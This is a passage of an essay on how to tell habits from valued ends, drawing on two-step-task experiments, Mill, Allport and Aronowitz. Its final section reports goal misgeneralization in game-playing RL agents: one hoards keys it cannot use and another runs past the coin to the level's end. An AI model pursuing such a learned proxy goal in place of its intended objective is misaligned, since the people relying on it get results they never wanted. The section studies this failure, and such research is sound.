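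Another test leaves the food unspoiled and makes the rat choose between food and more light. After the light comes on, the rat can either take a pellet, which ends the trial, or press the lever to see the light again. If it values the light only because the light predicts the pellet, a hungry rat that understands the arrangement should take the pellet. If it also values the light for its own sake, it should sometimes put off eating to turn the light on again, as learner E puts off opening the chest. The longest delay it accepts would give a rough measure of how much it values the light apart from the food.

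## People who choose goals by habit and plan how to reach them

The rats may have learnt to turn on the light by trial and error. People can plan how to get what they want, but they first have to choose a goal. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people choose goals by habit and plan how to reach them. If so, the same behaviour can have a habitual goal and still be flexible in how it reaches that goal.

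Their experiments adapt a game that psychologists call the *two-step task*, which Daw and others introduced in 2011 to separate model-free from model-based choice.

### Two spaceships and a rare detour

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a version with a space-travel story. The player first picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time (a *common* transition) and to the other planet 30% of the time (a *rare* transition). On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, which may give the player treasure worth money. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

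Suppose the left ship usually flies to the red planet and the right ship to the purple one. The player takes the left ship, lands on purple by a rare transition, and gets treasure there. A planner concludes that purple is worth another visit and switches to the right ship, which goes there 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the left ship. A player who chooses by cached action values tends to take the left ship again, because taking it was just followed by a reward.

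| Last trial | Cached action values favour | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | The same ship | The same ship |
| Rare transition, treasure | The same ship | The other ship |
| Common transition, no treasure | The other ship | The other ship |
| Rare transition, no treasure | The other ship | The same ship |

The two methods disagree only after rare transitions. Real players' choices show a mixture of the two. Treasure makes players more likely to choose the same ship again after either kind of transition, but the increase is larger after a common one. The mixture also changes with circumstances, and players who had to hold two numbers in memory during a trial showed almost no sign of planning.

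Planning barely raises earnings in this game, so failing to plan isn't necessarily a mistake. Among 197 players, Kool and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.10 between how much people planned and how much they earned, which wasn't significant. In a newer version, each trial begins at one of two starting points, and a given ship always flies to the same planet. People planned more in this version, and the correlation was 0.55 among 184 players. They planned more still on trials with five times the usual reward, whereas higher stakes made no difference in the original game. Someone who ignores a new route may therefore think it isn't worth the effort, so a novel-means test should make the new route worth taking.

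The newer version also helps show where people store value. A player who stores only action values and finds treasure after leaving from one starting point learns nothing about the ships at the other. To transfer the lesson, a player must connect the treasure with the planet and know which ships go there. Kool and colleagues treat this transfer as a sign of planning, though a cached value for the planet and a one-step map would be enough to produce it.

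### A reward that says nothing about blue

The original two-step task has only six states that a player could aim for, but ordinary life offers far too many possible goals to compare. It takes less computation to store how rewarding each goal has been in a given situation and reuse that value. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist for whom getting interviews was a good goal yesterday and will be a good goal today. The journalist can reuse the goal's value but still has to plan, because getting an interview with the president takes different steps from getting one with a dissident.

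Cushman and Morris looked for this combination using a game with four actions, two of which are available on each trial. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one, so a player who picks action 1 is presumably aiming for blue. But every action has the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. On the critical trials, the player aims for blue but lands on green and gets a reward there.

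Green is equally likely whatever the player does, so a planner choosing between blue and red should ignore this reward. A learner with cached action values will credit action 1, which it has just taken, but not action 3. A learner that stores values for goals will credit aiming for blue, and will then favour any action that leads there.

In an invented example, aiming for blue and aiming for red each have a stored value of 4, and the learning rate is 0.5. The player picks action 1, lands on green and gets 10. The value of aiming for blue rises to 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. If the next trial offers action 3 and an action that leads to red, the player compares 7 with 4 and picks action 3.

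| What the learner uses | Effect on choosing action 1 | Effect on choosing action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | None |
| Cached values for actions | More likely | None |
| Cached values for goals | More likely | More likely |

Players behaved as the bottom row predicts. According to Kool and colleagues, several experiments found that a reward on green affected whether players chose a different action with the same goal.

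People seem to have stored a value for the goal and used their knowledge of the game to tell that action 3 would lead to it. Planning alone can't explain the effect because the reward had no bearing on blue, and a cached value for action 1 can't explain why people chose action 3.

However, this knowledge is slight, because it covers only the immediate result of each action. Action 3 was also familiar to the players, who met the same four actions repeatedly and had probably earned rewards with all of them. The experiment shows that a value learnt through one route can guide people to another, but not that they would find a route they had never used.

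On the critical trials the player never reached blue, so the reward must have raised the value of aiming for blue, not of being there. Learner C's stored value for the key, by contrast, changes only when C gets a key. The players seem to have acquired a tendency to choose blue as a target more than a liking for it.

### Habit or goal, asked twice

We have to ask separately whether a player who chose action 3 selected the goal out of habit and whether they selected the action out of habit. The player chose the action for what it would bring about. If action 3 stopped leading to blue, a player who knew this and still wanted blue would presumably choose something else. But the choice of blue as a goal depended on a past reward that gave no reason to aim for it.

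Someone who exercises every morning may also choose the goal by habit and plan how to reach it. If the gym is closed, they go for a run or look up the swimming pool's opening hours, and neither is an automatic response to waking up. Yet they may set about exercising simply because it is seven o'clock, even when they have a fever and exercise will harm them.

This adds another possibility to the top right-hand cell of the earlier table. An agent that keeps finding new routes to a useless key may value it for its own sake, have a stale value for it, or pick it as a goal out of habit. Pursuit by new means rules out only a habit of moving in a particular way.

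Measuring how a reward affects the next choice doesn't show how long people would keep aiming for blue once the rewards were worthless. An experimenter could test this by making the points worthless and then offering an unfamiliar action that leads to blue. A player who took that action would be pursuing blue flexibly and without the original payoff, but we'd still have to check whether they stopped after thinking about it or after a few disappointments.

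People may persist more with goals of avoiding punishment than with goals of seeking reward. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* presents evidence that people stuck with their goal when avoiding punishment, but reports only a trend toward doing so when they were seeking reward. People also planned more when seeking reward than when avoiding punishment.

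### Planning a few steps and then reading off a value

Habit and planning can also contribute to a single calculation, as they did in learner C. In general, such a planner looks k steps ahead and calculates

value of an action = discounted rewards foreseen in those k steps + γᵏ × stored value at the point where the search stops

A choice depends entirely on cached values if k, the number of steps planned ahead, is zero, and entirely on planning if k is large enough to reach the end of the task. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call anything in between "plan-until-habit". To test whether people choose this way, they added a stage to the two-step task.

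Players made an opening choice that led to one of two middle states, then another choice that led to one of four final states. Both steps had common transitions (70%) and rare ones (30%). Only one final state at a time contained a point, which moved to another after about five trials. Fifteen players had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds.

A final state that is rarely reached from one middle state is commonly reached from the other, so a full planner has to consider both transitions before deciding whether to repeat an opening choice that led to a reward. Someone who looks one step ahead and then relies on a stored value tries to return to the middle state that came before the reward.

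| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Full planning | One step, then a stored value | Stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Keramati and colleagues compared combinations of these methods and found that a mixture of full and one-step planning best explained the opening choices of both groups. Choosing by stored values alone played no part in the best-fitting models. The hurried group relied more on one-step planning, and the other group showed a stronger effect of full planning.

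The results are a little uneven when we look only at what players did after the previous trial. One-step planning had a larger effect in the hurried group after a reward (p = 0.034), but the groups didn't differ after an unrewarded trial (p = 0.9). With fifteen people in each group, we can't say much about the size of the difference.

The opening choice never earned anything by itself, so a player who looked one step ahead and counted the rest as zero would have had no preference between the two options. Players did have a preference, so they must have used some estimate of what lay beyond the first step. A cached value explains the preference by providing that estimate. People who relied on a cached value after one step in the opening choice also tended to rely more on cached values at the next choice, which suggests that some people generally plan less deeply than others.

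A person in a hurry may therefore pursue a middle state much as if it were the goal. This supports the earlier suggestion of giving an agent more time to think, although Keramati and colleagues tested different people under each of the two time limits.

Keramati and colleagues note that habitual goal selection doesn't explain their data. In their game, aiming for the same state again means repeating the same opening choice, so a habit of choosing goals would make people repeat a rewarded choice after any combination of transitions, as stored action values would. Players did not follow that pattern. This is compatible with Cushman and Morris's results, but it suggests that people don't choose goals by habit in every task. Storing values for goals saves the most effort when there are many possible goals, but this game had only four final states, and the best guess was usually the state where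 the point had last appeared.

### Actions that run off as a sequence

When people in the two-step task tend to repeat a rewarded first choice after a rare transition, researchers take this as evidence of cached action values. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) propose instead that people chain actions together and carry them out without checking what happens in between. Someone who decides to eat somewhere across the road walks to the crossing, looks left and goes over, without treating each step as a new decision. On this account, people select the sequence by planning and carry it out by habit.

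Suppose a player presses the left key, then the right key, and gets money. They may learn that "left, then right" pays and repeat the pair. If the money came after a rare transition, the player will appear to have a cached value for pressing left, even though they chose the whole pair for its expected result.

Dezfouli and Balleine tested this with fifteen people, who each played 270 trials of a version with slot machines instead of planets. They used the same two keys for both choices. If people were performing the two key presses as a single sequence, they should have repeated both after a reward, even when the first press brought up a different slot machine, where the earlier reward gave no reason to repeat the second press.

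As predicted, after a reward, people tended to repeat the second press on the other machine only if they had also repeated their opening press. Reward by itself had no significant effect on whether they repeated the second press, so they can't simply have learnt that one key was good and applied this to both machines. After a reward, they were also quicker to make the second press when it completed the old pair than when it didn't.

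Dezfouli and Balleine conclude that sequences are enough to explain the habitual choices in their task, but accept that they haven't ruled out every model-free account. For example, a sequence could itself have a cached value, and they can't tell from their experiment whether people chose sequences by planning or by past reward.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, reply that the explanation depends on an unusual feature of the task, its all-or-nothing payoff. A player can think of such a game as having just two endings, money and no money, and learn which pairs of actions tend to end in money without keeping track of the state in between.

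They therefore replaced the all-or-nothing payoff with amounts from −5 to 5. Treating each amount as a separate ending would now require eleven endings and 44 transition probabilities, so it is much easier to treat each second action in each middle state as having its own changing payoff. A planner that chooses sequences will then link a good payoff to the middle state it came from. If a rare transition led to that state, the planner will favour a sequence that starts with the other opening action, which usually leads there, and so it no longer behaves like a learner with cached action values.

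In two experiments with payoffs of this kind, people still showed the effect of reward that cached action values predict. They also showed signs of choosing whole sequences by planning. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use both. This seems the most reasonable reading, since someone who chains actions together can also store values for single ones.

The earlier evidence for habitual goals is also hard to explain by learnt sequences of actions. Learning that a sequence beginning with action 1 is rewarded gives a player no reason to choose action 3. But sequences matter for the novel-means test, because an agent can seem to pursue a goal when it is only completing a familiar series of movements. An experimenter can check for this by changing something halfway. Someone completing a sequence will tend to make the next movement anyway, whereas someone aiming for the key should adjust.

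### Habits that look like planning

In *Simple plans or sophisticated habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan raise the possibility that people who seem to plan in the two-step task have instead learnt responses to a richer description of their situation, which might include what happened on the last trial as well as what is on the screen now.

Take a learner with four stored responses:

- After treasure on red, take the left ship.
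- After treasure on purple, take the right ship.
- After no treasure on red, take the right ship.
- After no treasure on purple, take the left ship.

If the left ship usually flies to red and the right ship to purple, this learner makes the same choice as a planner in every row of the earlier two-step table, without having to represent where the ships go. Ordinary reward could teach it these responses. The aliens' chances of giving treasure change slowly, so a planet that has just yielded treasure is fairly likely to do so again. After treasure on purple, the right ship will therefore lead to treasure more often than the left ship, and the learner can form a habit of choosing the right ship after that outcome.

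Researchers can mistake cached values for planning in an even simpler way. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that if one opening action is better than the other for a long stretch, a learner with cached values will come to choose it most of the time. Most rewarded common transitions and most unrewarded rare transitions will then follow that action. Since the learner usually repeats the better action anyway, it will seem to repeat its choice after the same trials as a planner would. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that this problem can't account for their own results, but it shows why a pattern of repeated choices is indirect evidence of planning.

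A sophisticated habit could perhaps also explain Cushman and Morris's result. On ordinary trials, players might learn to respond to a reward by taking whichever available action goes with the colour they last aimed for, and then misapply that response after a reward on green. If every trial offered one action for each colour, there would be four possible pairs of actions. The player could have aimed for either colour on the last trial and either won or not, so they would need 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 stored responses, few enough to learn with practice. This player would seem to be planning a route to blue but wouldn't be using a map.

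To rule this out, an experimenter could introduce a fifth action, tell players that it usually leads to blue, and offer it for the first time just after a reward on green. None of the sixteen responses would include it. If the reward made players more likely to choose the new action on that first trial, they would have to be combining a value for blue with what they had just learnt about how to reach it.

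### When a route is new enough

The fifth action is a better test than another flight on a familiar ship because the player has no stored response to it. The player has had many chances to learn what works after a rare transition, even though such a transition makes a trial unusual. The test depends on whether any response the agent has already learnt would take it along the route, under any description of the situation it might be using.

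An agent may have such a response even if it has never taken the route. The route might resemble an old one, or the agent might have learnt to deal with blocked routes in general. Someone who has often found a side entrance when the front door was locked can try the side of an unfamiliar building without working out where that leads. This possibility is especially serious for a neural network trained on thousands of different mazes.

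The connection between the movements and the goal must be new, but the movements themselves can be familiar, as they are when someone walks to an unfamiliar place. The agent should learn about this connection without first earning a reward by making those movements. For example, an experimenter could tell a person that the ladder leads to the key, or let a rat explore the ladder when there is no key at the top.

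Even this could come from a stored response, because people may rehearse a route in their heads. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) in which people first learnt that option A was better than option B at the start of a short game. They then practised separately in the states that the two options led to, and learnt that B's state was now better than A's. Back at the start, they moved towards B, although they hadn't experienced the whole route from B to the better reward.

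The researchers told players that only their choice at the start would now earn anything, so looking ahead gave them no reason to switch. A memory task during this last phase did not affect the shift towards B, but one during the earlier separate practice weakened it. A short rest before the last phase strengthened it. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people had simulated the route in the meantime and used these simulations to update their cached values.

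People can therefore have a cached value for a route they have never taken. The value comes from a map and from what they expected at the end of the route, so it is quite unlike a habit formed by repeated reward. But it can be out of date by the time they use it. Someone who rehearsed the climb to the key while the chest was full might later make the climb without thinking about the chest again.

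To test whether a person is planning at the moment of choice, an experimenter should reveal the new route just beforehand, leaving no time to rehearse it. Adding a memory task during the choice would also help, because it should interfere with planning much more than with a stored response. If the person usually takes the new route without the memory task but often misses it with one, they are probably planning.

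They may still have chosen that goal by habit. A player who takes the fifth action the first time it appears has planned how to reach blue, but may be aiming for blue only because a reward happened to appear on green.

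## The miser, the retired sailor and the dancer

The idea that flexible pursuit reveals an end is older than any of these experiments. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If nothing is in the way, the filings move straight to the magnet and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card, whereas Romeo climbs a wall or finds a way round it.

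James offered this as a sign that a creature has a mind, not as a way to find out why Romeo wants Juliet. A suitor who was after her family's money would climb the same wall. Under the proposed mark, the climb would also count as evidence that Juliet is an end in herself.

The mark works as a definition only if everything an agent pursues by new means is an end in itself, and the agent pursues every such end by new means when the old ones fail. Ordinary people provide counterexamples to both claims.

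### The miser and the couple saving for a house

Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he has to explain why people also seem to want other things, such as money, for their own sake. He says money starts out no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and its worth lies in what it buys. But people come to want it for its own sake because they have long associated it with those things. Mill's evidence is that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade.

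Mill's description fits a miser, though he doesn't use the word. A miser whose business fails may take in a lodger, sell the furniture or learn to trade shares, none of which has ever earned him anything. But a couple saving for a house may do the same things, and they want the money only for the house. So pursuing something by new means is not enough to make it an end.

To tell the miser from the couple, we have to take away whatever the money is for. A fair test would leave the money its purchasing power but remove every occasion for using it. Abolishing the currency wouldn't be fair, because notes that buy nothing are hardly money any more, and even a miser might lose interest in them. Suppose the miser and an ordinary saver each learn that they have a month to live. Both are well looked after, and neither has any person or cause to leave money to. The saver now has no reason to take in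 a lodger. If the miser thinks it over, agrees that he will never spend the rent, and takes in the lodger anyway, he is no longer seeking money for what it will buy. He has to think it over first because otherwise, like learner C, he might be relying on a stored value without looking any further.

The miser might also be acting out of habit. Mill distinguishes desire from will and says that a purpose can become habitual, so that a person keeps willing something they no longer desire, sometimes against their deliberate preference. This is close to Cushman and Morris's proposal that people choose goals by habit. After forty years of setting out each morning to make money, a man may still do it resourcefully but get no satisfaction from the result.

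Mill would presumably look at the man's feelings. He says that someone who wants money for itself is happy to possess it, or thinks he would be, and unhappy when he fails to get it. On Mill's account, money has become part of the man's happiness. But Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), objects that coins can't be part of a feeling. In Moore's view, Mill treats a means to an end as part of that end, and so destroys the distinction between means and ends that his own theory relies on.

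A kinder reading is that the pleasure of knowing he is rich is part of the miser's happiness. That avoids the absurdity but seems to turn the money back into a means, this time to a feeling. The rat that works for a light raised the same difficulty, but we can ask the miser whether he would take a pill that gave him the same satisfaction for life in exchange for everything in his safe. If he refuses, it's hard to maintain that he only wanted the feeling. Mill holds that desiring a thing for itself and finding the thought of it pleasant are the same, so he could say that the miser refuses because the thought of an empty safe is painful. But then the thought that pleases the miser is about money, so money is still what he wants.

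### The sailor who became a banker

The American psychologist Gordon Allport called this kind of change "functional autonomy". In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer lives off its seed. He was opposing theories that traced every adult interest to a few instincts. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and grew to love it. The man is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea, perhaps more than ever.

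The banker would probably pass the novel-means test. He might buy a boat or move to the coast, although neither has ever earned him a wage. He does at least as well on the other question, because the original end no longer motivates him.

Allport's other evidence is more mixed. An experimenter put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many extra cleaning movements, though a microscope showed no irritation. Molluscs that burrowed with the tide kept to its rhythm for several days in a laboratory. Other rats, trained on a long path to a goal, kept using it for a time after they had learnt a shorter one. These cases show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the animal wants anything. The rats on the long path clearly lack the proposed mark, since they had a better route and didn't take it.

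Allport later divided functional autonomy into two kinds, which he describes in his half of Allport and Murray's encyclopedia entry *Personality*. *Perseverative* autonomy comes from feedback mechanisms in the nervous system. *Propriate* autonomy comes from a person's self-image and long-range striving. It is named after the *proprium*, Allport's word for whatever people experience as warm, central and important to who they are.

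Allport's division depends on how closely a motive is bound up with the self, whereas whether something is a habit depends on whether the person would stop if its outcome changed. In many cases the perseverative kind still corresponds to habit and the propriate kind to value, as with the molluscs' rhythm and a scientist's devotion to research. But student materials from McGraw Hill give addictive behaviours as an example of the perseverative kind, and people with an addiction can be very inventive in getting hold of a drug. Conversely, someone may say grace in exactly the same words at every meal because their faith is central to who they are.

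David McClelland, another American psychologist, replied in 1942 that functionally autonomous motives are merely slow to extinguish. On this view, the banker's longing is a learnt response that hasn't yet died out. Allport had already accepted that a conditioned reflex usually dies out if reward never follows, but he pointed to lifelong phobias that begin with a single frightening event. Phobias are weak evidence against McClelland, though, because someone who avoids dogs never learns that most dogs are harmless. Similarly, the banker is never at sea, so nothing corrects whatever value the sea has for him. Allport says such a longing can grow stronger while the banker stays ashore, which a cached value wouldn't do, but he offers the sailor as a common-sense illustration and measured nothing.

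A better test would be to give the banker a boat and ten years to sail it. If the sea attracted him only because it had once brought wages, a decade of unpaid sailing should weaken the attraction. If he sailed as eagerly as ever, McClelland's reply would be much less convincing, although the banker might have found some other reward, such as company.

*Theories of Personality* (Feist and Feist, 2021) reports that Allport's 1961 list of what is not functionally autonomous includes behaviour that requires primary reinforcement, meaning basic rewards such as food. So if the banker's love of the sea needed an occasional wage to last, even Allport wouldn't count it as functionally autonomous. He and McClelland could agree on the ten-year test but disagree about what its result would be.

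### The dancer, who has nowhere else to get to

William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, objected that if activities could become their own motives, the most practised ones, such as walking and getting dressed, should motivate us most, yet we do them for the sake of other things. Allport answered that a skill can be its own motive only while it is unfinished. A learner driver is keen to master driving, but once driving is automatic, it is just a way to get somewhere. Art and science continue to motivate people because nobody ever perfects them.

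This may well describe a dancer who is trying to improve, but it doesn't explain the banker, whose longing for the sea isn't a skill he is still learning. Allport also seems to have changed his mind, since Feist and Feist report that his 1961 list of things that are not functionally autonomous includes habits still being formed. He had already acknowledged in a footnote to the 1937 paper that some people like walking, or talking for its own sake, without suggesting that they are still learning how.

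Suppose a woman dances in her kitchen most evenings. Nobody watches or pays her, and she isn't doing it for exercise. She dances for the sake of dancing, but it's hard to say what a new means to dancing would be. The miser's money is separate from the ways of getting it, whereas dancing consists of the movements themselves. If we stop her from making them, we take away the end as well as the means.

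We could treat the chance to dance as the thing she pursues. If builders were relaying the kitchen floor, she might dance in the garage, and if she hurt her ankle, she might do tedious exercises to recover, as plenty of dancers would. Or she might read a book until the floor was finished and hardly mind. "For its own sake" describes why someone values a thing, and they may value it only a little. So she can value dancing as an end in itself and never pursue it by new means.

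This dancer would count as a creature of habit by the two questions alone, because she uses only the usual route and carries on although nothing further comes of it. We could test whether she is one by applying outcome devaluation to the dancing itself. Suppose an ear infection makes turning unpleasant, and she discovers this on a staircase at work. If she dances because she enjoys it, she should leave the radio off that evening. If the kitchen and the hour merely trigger her dancing, she should start and then feel sick. The same test would help determine whether a rat has come to value pressing a lever for its own sake.

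### What the agent would do if it could

People may also fail to take a new route because they don't know of one. Suppose a grandmother wants to talk to her grandson abroad, but only knows how to ring him from the telephone in the hall. When the line fails, she waits instead of looking for another route, even though hearing from him may be an end in itself for her if anything is. A person might also know of a route but lack the skill to take it, like someone who can't swim across the river that separates them from a friend.

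A natural defence is that the mark concerns what the agent would do if it knew of another route and could take it. This works well for the grandmother, who will ring her grandson at once if a neighbour lends her a mobile phone and shows her how to use it. Someone who rang every Sunday purely out of habit might not use the mobile.

But the defence needs a limit on how much we may give the agent. For example, learners A and B from the simulated maze both kept trying the closed door.

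| Agent | What we supply | Takes the new route? |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | A mobile phone and a short lesson | Yes |
| Learner B | A map and a way of searching it | Yes |
| Learner A | A map and a way of searching it | No |

With a map and a way of searching it, B would see that the climb leads to the key room, find its stored value of 10 for opening the chest from there, and climb. But B would then be something like learner C. Almost any agent with a suitable cached value would pass if given the same upgrade, so passing would show little more than that the agent stores a value somewhere. It would still distinguish these agents from A, which stores no values and would keep repeating itself even with a perfect map.

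A sensible limit is to supply facts and physical means but no new ways of thinking. The grandmother can already use the news that there is a phone, but B can't use the news that there is a ladder. With this limit, an experimenter can test the defence by revealing a new route, but the defence no longer covers agents that can't plan at all. A newborn may like warmth for its own sake, yet no information about blankets will lead it to fetch one.

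The kitchen dancer is a further problem, because she knows about the garage and could easily go there. We might add that the agent must take the new route only if it requires little enough effort. That is reasonable so long as we fix the amount of effort in advance, for example by making the new route no more trouble than the old one. If we instead say that the route must require no more effort than the end is worth to the agent, we can explain away any failure by saying that the agent didn't think it worth the effort. We would then need to know how much the agent values the thing before we could apply the mark, so the mark couldn't help us find out.

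### A man who forgets what he knows about birds

A person may know of an easy way to promote what they value, and be able to use it, but still not do so. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Hamza, who always picks whichever of his options helps birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes and chooses double, which are slightly better for birds on average. Hamza knows that a visible coating on the glass matters much more, but he doesn't think of it when he works out what his options are.

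A defender of the mark could say that Hamza would have bought coated windows if the shop assistant had mentioned them. That seems a fair addition, since a reminder doesn't give him a new value. Aronowitz concludes, more radically, that someone who regularly fails to think in terms that matter to birds is ambivalent about them.

She arrives at it by asking where an agent's values are located. Like Marklund and colleagues, she loosely links stored value to instrumental value and reward to intrinsic value. On the simplest version of this view, to value something is to receive reward in its presence or while taking part in it. This version fits the dancer's case better than the proposed mark does, because reward comes while the dancer dances, whether or not she could get to it another way. It also agrees with the earlier verdict on learners C and E, because C had only a stored estimate for the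 key and E had a reward.

Aronowitz thinks the simple view leaves something out. An agent has to divide the world into options before it can attach values to them, and she argues that this division can also contain values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a convinced atheist. Masha no longer thinks it's important to keep meat and dairy apart, yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "meat or dairy?" On Aronowitz's account, part of Masha still values her old way of life.

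She argues that such divisions have causes beyond what a person now finds rewarding, including past commitments and language. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, but the German speakers did not.

This is good evidence that the divisions have a history apart from current reward, but a trace of an old value needn't be a value. If Masha would make no effort to keep meat and dairy apart, and wouldn't mind if someone mixed them, a habit of thought seems enough to explain her question, just as habit explains why someone reaches for a light switch where it used to be.

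Aronowitz describes a man called Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he begins to plan as his brother does. On her view, Zaid now has some reason to start caring about birds, whereas on the simple view he would be making a mistake. Her verdict is attractive, though she isn't sure people will find it intuitive. But Zaid's habit could lead him to care about birds without already being a way of caring about them.

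### Jobs that people never come to love

A broader proposal is that values in general grow out of what was once merely useful. A child starts with a few wants and finds strategies for satisfying them. The strategies that work become values, which call for further strategies, and some of those become values too. On this view, we don't need a sharp line between means and ends. We can describe a person's goals by which ones override which, and by how hard each would be to replace.

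Some people seem to start doing something for one reason and later value it for its own sake. Allport describes students who take a subject because it is compulsory and end up absorbed in it for life. He also describes mothers who at first look after an unwanted baby because they fear what the neighbours will say, and who later stand by a grown child who brings them nothing but trouble.

But many people never come to love their jobs. A clerk who has collected 360 monthly salaries over thirty years may still hand in her notice the week she can afford to. Long association with reward is evidently not enough to create an end, which is a problem both for Mill's account of money and for the idea that rats acquire ends when a light is paired with food. People also leave jobs they find pleasant, so the explanation can't always be that dull work cancelled out whatever value the salary lent it. And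 people love some things the first time they try them, before those things have been useful for anything.

So the proposal needs an account of which strategies become values. Allport's examples suggest that skill is a factor, and he cites studies in which people's abilities and interests are correlated. But people also practise what they already like, so we can't infer from the correlation whether the skill or the interest came first.

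It also seems unwise to give up the distinction between means and ends. Someone who runs only because they think it protects their heart has a reason to stop if their doctor tells them it doesn't, while someone who loves running can hear the same news and keep going. If neither ever asks a doctor, both may run every morning for forty years, and it may be equally hard to get either of them to stop.

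## Game-playing agents that collect more keys than they can use

The maze of keys and chests comes from a real experiment. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it as a video game, choosing each move based on the picture on the screen. They described the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues.

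When the agent touches a key, the key goes into an inventory displayed in the top right corner. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys displayed in the inventory, which it already had, and kept trying for the rest of the game while chests remained unopened.

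### What the surplus keys cost

Koch and colleagues don't count the surplus keys, but the ratio of keys to chests gives a rough idea. In a maze with four chests and eight keys, an agent that takes every key has four it can't use.

A detour to collect one surplus key reduces the agent's reward only slightly. The discount factor in training was 0.999, so a delay of twenty steps lowers the discounted reward from a chest by about 2% (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). The agent loses far more reward when it goes after the inventory, because it gets nothing from the remaining chests. Average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but that drop includes both kinds of loss, and the mazes also differed.

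A fairer comparison is with an agent trained on mazes full of keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this comparison in a simpler version of the game. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least 7 keys in each test maze were useless. Unless about 10% of their training mazes also had surplus keys, agents with ordinary training did badly in the test but scored well on the substitute goal of collecting keys.

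A smaller share might not be enough. Suppose 1% of the training mazes have surplus keys, and an agent that keeps collecting keys it can't use earns nothing in those mazes. This lowers its average reward by at most 1% of the maximum, and training often leaves shortfalls of that size uncorrected.

One remedy is to train more often on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This worked well when the researchers calculated the best score exactly. When they estimated it from the agent's own best attempts, the more flexible of their two methods did worse than ordinary training in this game. These results help explain when agents learn to collect more keys than they can use, but they don't settle whether these agents value keys as ends.

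### The coin agent and the wall

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent played new ones with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though it sometimes bumped into it on the way.

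*Goal Misgeneralization* reports the same result. It also reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent, when retrained, again learnt the wrong goal.

The keys test and the coin test changed rather similar things:

| | Keys agent | Coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | New | New |
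| Route | New, but along ordinary corridors | New, but past familiar kinds of obstacle |
| Kind of action | Familiar | Familiar |
| Original end | Chests still give reward | The coin still gives reward |
| Broken link | Extra keys no longer open extra chests | The end of the level no longer has the coin |
| Learning during the test | None | None |

Neither test devalued the original end. Both resemble contingency degradation, except that the agents couldn't learn about the change. They were no longer training, and their networks had no memory, so the keys agent couldn't detect during a game that its last three keys had been useless. As with learner C once it can no longer learn, we can't tell from the agents' persistence whether keys are an end or a means with an out-of-date value.

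Collecting keys in new layouts is also weaker evidence of pursuit by new means than it seems. After practice in so many mazes, the agents could reach the keys with a general skill of following corridors, and the researchers never blocked the usual kind of route.

A further experiment with the coin agent shows that new layouts can be misleading. Both agents have an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates the value of what is on the screen. The critic helps train the actor, but the actor doesn't use its estimates to choose moves. In a sample of 950 images, the coin agent's critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to earlier parts, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall.

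Koch and colleagues then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it carried on through to the right. If it had been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or come back to it. Although the critic had stored a high value for being at the wall, the actor had learnt to move right.

Someone who had seen only ordinary levels might have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, since it got past unfamiliar obstacles to get there. Perhaps it wanted to be as far right as possible, which would also take it through the wall. To check, we could build a level where the only route to the far right starts with a long walk to the left. An agent that has only learnt to move right should get stuck.

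### Reward trains the agent without becoming its goal

The keys agent got reward only from chests, but, as the comparison with evolution suggested, this doesn't settle what it wants. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it, and that the trained network need not represent reward, let alone want it.

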